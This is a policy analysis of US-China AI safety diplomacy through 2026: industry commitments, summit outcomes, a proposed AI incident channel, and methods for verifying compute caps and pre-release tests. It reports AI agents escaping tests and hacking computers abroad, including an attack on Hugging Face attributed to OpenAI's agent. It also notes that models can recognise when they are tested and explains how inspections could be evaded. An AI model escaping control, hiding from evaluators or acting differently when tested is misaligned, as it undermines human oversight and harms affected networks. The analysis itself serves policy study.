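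These statements are better evidence that Chinese officials recognise the risk of losing control of AI than that they expect it to happen soon. TC260 can list a danger without estimating when it might happen, and most of the incidents that officials cite involved American models. Chan's explanation of why China would resist a slowdown therefore remains plausible. But that explanation gives China little reason to refuse incident notification, because an escaped American model could damage Chinese networks long before a Chinese developer built a similar one.

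### What Chinese researchers and developers have done

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, found that the number of papers on frontier AI safety published in China each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. It also found that regulators' concern had shifted from what AI systems say to what they do.

The companies have done less. According to Concordia figures reported by The Korea Times, only five of China's ten leading developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, had published safety test results with any release in the previous year. That standard is easy to meet, because a company that released many models needed to publish results for only one. The leading American developers normally publish test results with their main models, though there have been exceptions. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks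 before its safety documentation, and xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report.

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before most of the appeals described in this report. Its American rivals OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also signed. Each company promised to publish a framework defining when risks become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not.

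The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were, on paper, a common safety standard for American and Chinese developers, and even covered when to stop development. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that did nothing. The companies' frameworks were due by February 2025. METR compared the frontier safety policies of twelve companies that year, and none of them was Chinese.

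China's AI industry drew up separate commitments in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close links with the government. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about risks and support safety research. Like the Seoul commitments, these cover testing and openness, but they do not set a level of risk at which a company must stop. More of China's important developers signed them than signed the Seoul text, which suggests that Chinese companies more readily accept a safety promise from their own industry than one from a foreign summit. According to Concordia's figures, many companies had still not acted on the promise of openness.

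Moonshot took a more specific step before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026: it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the new model's improvement.

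For an open model, removing the material is more useful than teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. People who download the weights can often train away a refusal fairly cheaply, but they have to supply missing knowledge themselves, which a determined group could still do. Moonshot also published the weights of a model much better at hacking than its predecessor, so the measure limited the increase in danger without preventing it. The decision showed that a Chinese developer would accept a lower score on a useful skill without a treaty or an American regulator. Nothing links it to the American appeals, and Moonshot had its own reasons to avoid being the company whose model enabled a major attack.

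Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has argued for broad access to powerful AI, which fits both his company's business of giving its models away and Xi's continued support for open-source AI. Broad access and safety testing are compatible for most models. They conflict when a model fails a serious test, because the developer must then either withhold the weights or release them to everyone. Schaefer expected China to tighten its pre-release tests and its rules on what companies may publish, so Beijing may eventually make that choice for developers.

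No leading Chinese developer is known to have directly answered the July petition or Amodei's essay, but officials, state newspapers and academics replied. A company may not want to take a position on relations with the United States before its government does, and it may also have investors to consider. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed, and Moonshot has reportedly prepared to list. Zhao observed that financial pressure can speed up releases when investors want growth, or hold back training when a company cannot afford the compute.

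The American executives had asked little of Chinese developers. Altman spoke to Chinese researchers in 2023, but the executives addressed their 2026 appeals mainly to Washington. Amodei wanted American developers to give evaluators access, and he wanted governments to negotiate with Beijing. The parts of his essay that would affect DeepSeek or Moonshot soonest were meant to deny them chips and stop them from learning from American models.

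## What talks between governments have produced

The American executives addressed most of their appeals to Washington, because only a government could take them up with Beijing. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI safety on and off since November 2023. By December 2026, they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, but had not agreed on any rule for how a company develops or releases a model.

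### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and invited China despite objections from some British politicians. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the dangers together and gave developers a special responsibility for testing, but the declaration has no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. On the second day, leading companies and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed that states should help test new models before release.

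Two weeks later, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks of their own, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the delegations as badly matched. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions, which the US government had already said were not negotiable. The two sides issued no joint statement.

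The governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations that year. In March, China co-sponsored a non-binding American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one, also non-binding, on helping developing countries build AI skills.

Biden and Xi made their best-known statement on AI on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, where they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. The talks may have helped, but the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, so the main new element was Xi's public endorsement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's; the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy rather than whether to follow it.

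Such a statement is easy to make because each side promises only what it already wants to do. That also makes it a poor model for a joint limit on development, which each country would accept only if the other did. Official talks on AI then stopped for about a year and a half.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing on 14 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that day that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. He also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the work and "then roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. China had been asking since 2023 for countries to write the rules together, so it was unlikely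 to see the protocol the same way.

Five days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. His short statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date, agenda or list of participants, and does not mention Bessent's protocol.

The two countries did not sign an AI safety pact in Beijing, although some websites have since reported that they did. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Guo announced only an agreement to talk, which the leaders had not formalised.

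Specialists disagreed about how much the new talks should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would somewhat constrain Chinese AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism, with red lines for AI-assisted hacking, biological threats, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both plans too ambitious for a first phase. They recommended that technical experts from each government regularly compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining. Each country would then act for its own reasons, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel".

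Parallel action does not require either government to trust the other, but it cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gains by racing whatever its rival does. It could still help if the situation is closer to a stag hunt, because regular contact might persuade each side that the other is being careful.

### New York, September 2026

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York on 20 September. Reuters had reported on 21 July that talks were planned, and Quartz (2026) described them as the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. This time the two delegation heads had similar ranks and jobs, but neither is an AI specialist, and MacCarthy and Schonander had warned that senior officials would need technical experts with them.

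*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported four days before the meeting that Washington was willing to talk about dangers both countries faced. Lim and Kok summarised Beijing's position as taking AI safety seriously but opposing measures that could keep it from catching up. The meeting also covered trade, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, described the AI discussion as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues".

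After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two sides had established the dialogue and that the United States had proposed notification of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The next day, he said the countries would set up an "incident line" and then discuss protocols so that they could agree on the leading dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. His examples were uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including hackers.

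In the same interview, he rejected the idea that companies needed help to slow down. He said AI laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to" and held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. He therefore did not see the talks with China, which he led for the United States, as a way to arrange the joint slowdown that some developers wanted.

### Washington, four days later

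Xi's state visit to the United States lasted from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology on the last day, reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments then released lists of results that included AI. The paper is still right if a formal agreement means a signed text with obligations, but the summit did produce some results on AI.

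The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers AI in the seventh of its eight points. The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording. Less than a week after Bessent made his proposal, both governments had adopted it as an aim.

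Neither government's list mentions common tests, limits on development or rules for releasing models. The two governments also used different names for the subject. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry kept "AI" in its own list and said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Xi said at the White House that AI development must always be under human control. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said that the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S.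 relationship* (2026).

### What an incident channel would have to do

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and a day later is running on hacked computers at a Chinese port. The company has to notice and tell American officials. They then have to decide that the incident is serious enough to contact Beijing, reach the right person there, and explain that nobody ordered the attack. Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe them. The two sides may also need to share technical details to shut the agent down.

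The explanation may be the most useful part, because China might otherwise treat an accident as a deliberate American attack and retaliate. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two countries could use the channel to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis without first having to trust each other. He said it would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents.

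By 17 November, two months after the American proposal, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The reporting threshold could also cause trouble, because Bessent wants the protocols to cover hackers, whose attacks fall outside the American definition of a "control incident". The channel would need a separate category for those attacks.

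A line of communication also works only if the other side answers. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments also have reasons not to report AI incidents, since a report can reveal a weakness, embarrass an important company or expose an intelligence operation.

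Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought the channel would be easy to set up but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. He did not expect it to reduce competition. Lim and Kok noted that the plan did not involve private companies, although a developer would usually be the first to know that its agent had escaped. US federal guidance on reporting incidents is voluntary, so the government could learn about an incident too late to warn anyone.

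### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If officials follow through, this will be the first bilateral step towards shared technical tests, though exchanging practices would not commit either country to a common method.

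Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

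This appears to go much further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. The two governments left it out of every written statement they released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention military limits. Centrum.cz asked in its Czech report on the meeting, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, a commander could approve it once and then let AI choose hundreds of targets.

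Armed forces also have a strong reason to interpret the rule loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Requiring a human to check every decision would slow those decisions down. Even a clear military rule would not be a safety standard for frontier developers, because it would limit how armies use AI rather than how companies build it.

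According to the September lists, the governments would hold another exchange on AI in November. The leaders discussed AI at their Shenzhen summit, but press accounts describe no separate session of the dialogue and no working incident channel. Trade talks made more progress. The new Board of Trade, which the presidents also set up in 2026, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet for the first time soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, said that both sides might prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade and build trust before turning to AI and chips.

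### Miami and Manchester

The presidents have another chance on 14 and 15 December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). AI safety may not get much time. Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had cut down the agenda by July, and that sources described the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

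Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November in a statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

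The G20 includes both the United States and China, so Britain would not have to bring China in later, which is what most of the American companies proposed. But the group works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text or block it. Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, since Trump's treasury secretary and Xi already endorse it in general terms. Independent checks would be harder, because someone would have to judge a company's models and perhaps enter its laboratories. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

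Britain's position could also make it harder to win support for the compact. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He would therefore be asking the US and China to accept independent checks before Britain requires them of companies at home.

### What experts contributed

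The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its early leaders included John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Participants were discussing limits on military AI years before the 2024 nuclear statement, so they probably made the subject more familiar to officials. No public record shows that the presidents took their wording from the group. Sun, who explained how an incident channel might work, belongs to the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the dialogue.

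Experts also influenced the debate in print. A week before the Beijing summit, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* called for the two leaders to build a common understanding of AI's dangers rather than negotiate specific results. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander suggested that officials compare their methods for testing models before release, and perhaps promise to contact each other about urgent events between meetings. Bessent later described both ideas as parts of the dialogue.

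Despite the resemblance, he may have thought of these ideas without Brookings, since comparing notes and exchanging telephone numbers are standard first steps between rivals. Still, the official results look much more like these modest proposals than like the standards bodies and speed limits that developers wanted.

### How Mythos changed the talks

Many specialists think a single model did more to restart the talks than any appeal. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for renewed talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that official concern about AI then rose in both countries.

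Mythos made the danger from powerful models less abstract, and by the time of the Beijing summit the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses that such a model could exploit. Bessent's stated aim in Beijing was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which closely fits this worry. Both countries could share that aim without agreeing on who should lead in AI.

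China had another reason to talk. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their own systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and power companies therefore faced a new danger without the tool that could help them prepare. The dialogue has not given them access, and Triolo called Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington.

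Mythos is a weaker explanation for the incident channel. In May, Bessent spoke mainly about people misusing AI. By September, he was also worried about agents that nobody could control, and in the same interview he discussed both the Hugging Face break-in and the incident channel. The summer's accidents are the most obvious reason for the change.

Trade diplomacy gave the two governments occasions to discuss AI, since the presidents were already meeting to preserve their trade truce and Bessent manages relations with China as a whole. But trade does not explain why they added AI to the agenda, because Trump and Xi had met in South Korea in October 2025 to calm the same dispute and no AI dialogue followed. The important difference by May 2026 was probably Mythos.

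The two sides also give self-serving accounts of who needed the talks. Bessent said in May that they were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*). Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with other countries in July (Asia Times (2026)). However, those partnerships cannot explain the presidents' agreement to hold talks, because it came two months before them.

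### Whether companies had a seat

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all attended the Bletchley summit, as did representatives of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. Companies have been much less involved in the bilateral talks. Musk and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, and Huang also attended the Washington summit. American technology executives were guests at Xi's state banquet in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

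Although executives were near the presidents, none of these accounts describes them as having any role in the talks about AI safety. Unlike the developers who were calling for limits, Huang opposed a slowdown, and his company wanted to sell chips to China.

The developers had access to the American government. Bessent said in May that it was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their upcoming models, and called them "very good partners". The developers could have used these conversations to explain the dangers or ask for talks with China. The public does not know whether they did, so their private influence may have been larger than their public appeals suggest.

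### How much the appeals caused

An appeal could have caused a meeting only if it came before officials decided to hold one. The table compares the dates.

| Official step | Appeals before it | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | OpenAI's call for an inspectorate and the statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Considerable |
| Biden and Xi agree to talks, November 2023 | The same, and Altman's speech to Beijing | Possible, but indirect |
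| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Altman's and Amodei's calls for a democratic lead | Little or none |
| Agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | Chris Lehane's offer of a seat for China, one day earlier | Little or none |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The employees' letter in July and Amodei's essay on 12 September | Small at most |

The companies' strongest claim to have influenced talks between governments is the Bletchley summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in London on 24 May 2023 and announced the summit two weeks later. The executives probably helped convince him to hold it, though they don't deserve all the credit, since prominent scientists were giving similar warnings. The summit brought China into a discussion of the most serious risks.

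Their influence on the 2026 talks is much harder to find. Lehane spoke only hours before Trump met Xi, and the Carnegie Endowment had already noted that AI was on the agenda. Officials were planning the September talks by 21 July, a week before the employees published their letter. Amodei's essay, which included a sentence about sharing incident information with Beijing, appeared eight days before Bessent met He. That was early enough to influence Bessent's proposal, but MacCarthy and Schonander had suggested something similar in July. Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international incident reporting three days after Bessent announced his proposal.

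The results also suggest that the developers' appeals did not drive the talks. If they had, a limit on development or a common release test should at least have been on the agenda. Instead, Bessent told the laboratories to slow down by themselves. He also said that the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump had dismissed the calls for limits as a conspiracy days before the September talks.

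Appeals can also influence officials gradually, by making an idea respectable before they need it. The executives had been warning about uncontrolled AI since 2023, so officials who heard about the Hugging Face attack already had a way to understand it. Such influence is plausible but almost impossible to measure.

Anthropic's largest effect on diplomacy probably came from building Mythos and announcing what it could do. The announcement was partly a warning, so it overlaps somewhat with the company's appeals. But governments responded to a demonstrated ability that threatened their banks. General warnings over the previous three years had produced one short meeting in Geneva and a sentence about nuclear weapons.

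## Checking compliance and agreeing terms

Washington and Beijing can hold talks and exchange warnings without checking up on each other. With a binding limit on their companies, each government would want evidence that the other was complying. They would also have to agree on terms, even though one country is ahead and the other wants to catch up. David Sacks thought the checking alone was impossible, which is true for some rules but too pessimistic for others. In September 2026, the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* reported his comparison with Cold War nuclear agreements: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

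### The tools available

Nuclear treaties depend on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, which looked similar from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by the radiation from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to show that AI does not yet have a measurement that experts everywhere would accept as showing that a model will cause harm.

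Chips are physical objects, and companies need thousands of them to train a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a company used its declared chips as it said, and that nobody is using undeclared ones. The evidence could come from security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as electricity use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. A government could combine these sources to avoid depending on any one of them.

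The sources that rely on people could start soon, but they fail if everyone who knows about a breach keeps quiet. Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade the technical sources until engineers had made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, but that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. The paper added that more access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement reached soon would therefore have to rely on fairly intrusive inspections.

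Existing laws offer little basis for checking compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European and American rules based on compute thresholds relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent way to check them.

### Tests before release

To enforce a release test, inspectors have to know that the model they tested is the one the company released. This is easy for an open-weight model, because inspectors can compare the published file with the one they tested. It is harder for a closed model, because the developer will not hand over the weights and the tester wants to keep the questions secret. If the two sides are rival governments, the questions themselves might also be sensitive, since a good test of biological weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

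A pilot in November 2026 showed one way to test a model without the developer seeing the questions or the testers seeing the model's weights. The pilot, described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The two sides first check a signed fingerprint of the software that will run in the enclave. The developer then uploads the model, the testers upload the questions, and the enclave shuts down after producing the scores. Google used this method to test a small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute.

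The method still requires trust in the company that made the chip, which could break the protection by leaking its secret keys or colluding with the cloud provider. In the pilot, an American company made the chip and Google owned the data centre. A Chinese tester would have little reason to trust that arrangement, as would an American tester using a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

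If inspections worked as intended, a rival would learn only a model's scores, but for an unreleased model even those are valuable because they show how far ahead its developer is. Inspectors could still miss a dangerous ability that the tests failed to bring out, and some models can now recognise when they are being tested. Inspectors could also miss changes made after the test, unless they kept comparing the tested model with the one customers were using.

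### Incident reports

Inspectors cannot confirm by visiting a site that nothing has gone wrong there, and can only find out later that a government or company kept quiet about an incident. When an AI agent breaks into computers abroad, as OpenAI's did, the victims have their own evidence. But an accident that stays inside a laboratory leaves traces only in the company's records and its staff's memories, so outsiders may learn of it only from a whistleblower.

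A clear reporting rule would at least make it a breach to stay silent about an incident. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) suggested a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, which New York state already uses. The article's list of reportable incidents includes theft of a model's weights, harmful attacks by AI acting on its own, failure of biological safeguards and significant loss of control. To limit what a report revealed to a rival, the two governments could describe what happened and who might be affected, but leave out how the attack worked unless the other side needed to know that to stop it.

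### A cap on training compute

The most detailed draft of a US-China limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

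This cap is very low. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as much compute as it allows, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared the cap with three other proposed caps, one of 10²⁵ operations and two of 10²⁷. According to GCSP, guidance from China's TC260 and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress both use a threshold of around 10²⁶ operations to identify the most powerful models for closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

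Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best, and a company might achieve 40% of that in practice. The data centre could then perform about 10²⁵ operations a month. If the company proves that it spent 95% of them on serving customers, about 5 × 10²³ a month remain unexplained. At that rate, the company would need over 16 years to exceed a cap of 10²⁶, but only two months to exceed a cap of 10²⁴. Inspectors would need almost perfect accounts to enforce the lower cap.

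The company could prove its figures by letting inspectors re-run a sample of its work in a data centre that both governments trusted, but no such data centre exists yet. Power meters would help, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, and limit it much more when inspectors can also re-run the declared work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposed placing a secure processor beside each chip to issue a "receipt" for the chip's calculations, so that inspectors could add up all the calculations that went into a model. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

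Accounts cover only chips that inspectors know about. The table uses the same assumptions to show how many undeclared H100s would be enough to exceed each cap in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that satellites reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment.

| Cap on one training run | H100s that could exceed it in a year | Would satellites probably find them? |
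|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 80 | No |
| 10²⁵ | About 800 | No |
| 10²⁶ | About 8,000 | Borderline |
| 10²⁷ | About 80,000 | Yes, unless somebody hid them well |

The satellite figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records provide another check. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Reaching even the highest cap in the table would take fewer than a tenth of those chips.

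New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company makes the machines it needs. But China is building its own chip industry, so American inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese factories too.

A cap also becomes harder to enforce over time. Amodei estimated that the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. If the compute required falls at the same rate, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 6 × 10²⁴ after two years to keep out the same models. About 500 chips could exceed that lower cap in a year, and satellites that could barely detect violations of the original cap would be of little use for finding so few chips.

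Inspectors would learn how much computing power a country has and where it keeps it, which could be useful to military planners. Less intrusive checks would reveal less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers, without inspectors entering the building. American officials could use such checks to enforce export controls now and find out whether the checks would be good enough for a treaty.

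### Limits on automated research

Amodei's "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers could have made about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them in a big data centre. Inspectors there could review the code of each large training run for undeclared methods, and might catch the results of secret research even if they had missed the research itself.

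Scher lists 28 possible measures. An agreement could place full-time auditors in each important laboratory, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. AI systems could read a company's code and the instructions it gives its research agents, and alert a person only when they found a possible breach. Whistleblowers could receive money and, if necessary, asylum for themselves and their families. The American securities regulator already pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

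Measures that rely on people become weaker as companies automate their research. A secret project today needs skilled researchers, any of whom might reveal it, but one run mostly by AI agents would need chips and very few people. Scher therefore considered secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI learned to do most research before governments reached an agreement.

These checks would also reveal the most to a rival. A developer's code and research plans are among its most valuable secrets, and neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek would welcome an auditor from the other's government. Amodei proposed that American companies choose their own evaluators, but Beijing would learn little from them unless it trusted them. Even checking his waiting period between finishing a model and using it to build the next would require inspectors to know when the company finished the model and what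 its researchers did with it afterwards.

### How long a pause could hold

A government has to discover a breach early enough to restart its own research before the other side gains a decisive lead, but it does not have to prevent every breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time a government would have to do this if a leading country and a follower six months behind both paused.

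If the follower secretly carried on, it would need 12 months to catch up in Gan's example, twice its original lag. This is because about 81% of its progress at first comes from learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have up to a year to notice and respond.

The follower would need less time to catch up as the pause went on, because both countries would keep adding chips. By the end of the second year, its larger stock would let it catch up in less than six months. The leader would need closer and more expensive monitoring to deter the follower, and in the example the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit of the agreement after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come after 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the pause would not be worth starting. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", a scenario for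 a US-China agreement, has a five-year pause.

Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the pattern matters more than the exact number of months. A research pause becomes less stable every month if chips keep piling up. Negotiators could slow this by limiting new data centres as well, but both countries would give up far more, because they also need those data centres to run the AI that people already use. Gan also left out the risk that inspections will expose military secrets, which some scholars consider a main reason arms control is rare.

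### Chips in exchange for safety

Even with perfect inspections, the two governments would disagree about what to limit. China would not want to freeze its models while they were behind American ones. Scher and colleagues admitted that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead. One compromise would be for the United States to relax its chip controls in return for China accepting safety rules.

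Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejected that trade the day before the presidents met in Beijing. Singer, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, also thought a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition was unrealistic and undesirable. He recommended limiting talks to extreme risks, starting with how each country tests its models.

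Gan's model strongly supports his position. In it, a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Selling China enough chips to get it to agree could therefore make the agreement much harder to police. China could also keep the chips if it later broke its promise.

Selling chips abroad would be less risky if the sales came with inspections. Baker and colleagues suggested that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China would get computing power for hospitals and factories, and American inspectors would check whether anyone used it for a forbidden training run. But Chinese officials already distrust American chips that can report their location, so they might well refuse chips that reported much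 more.

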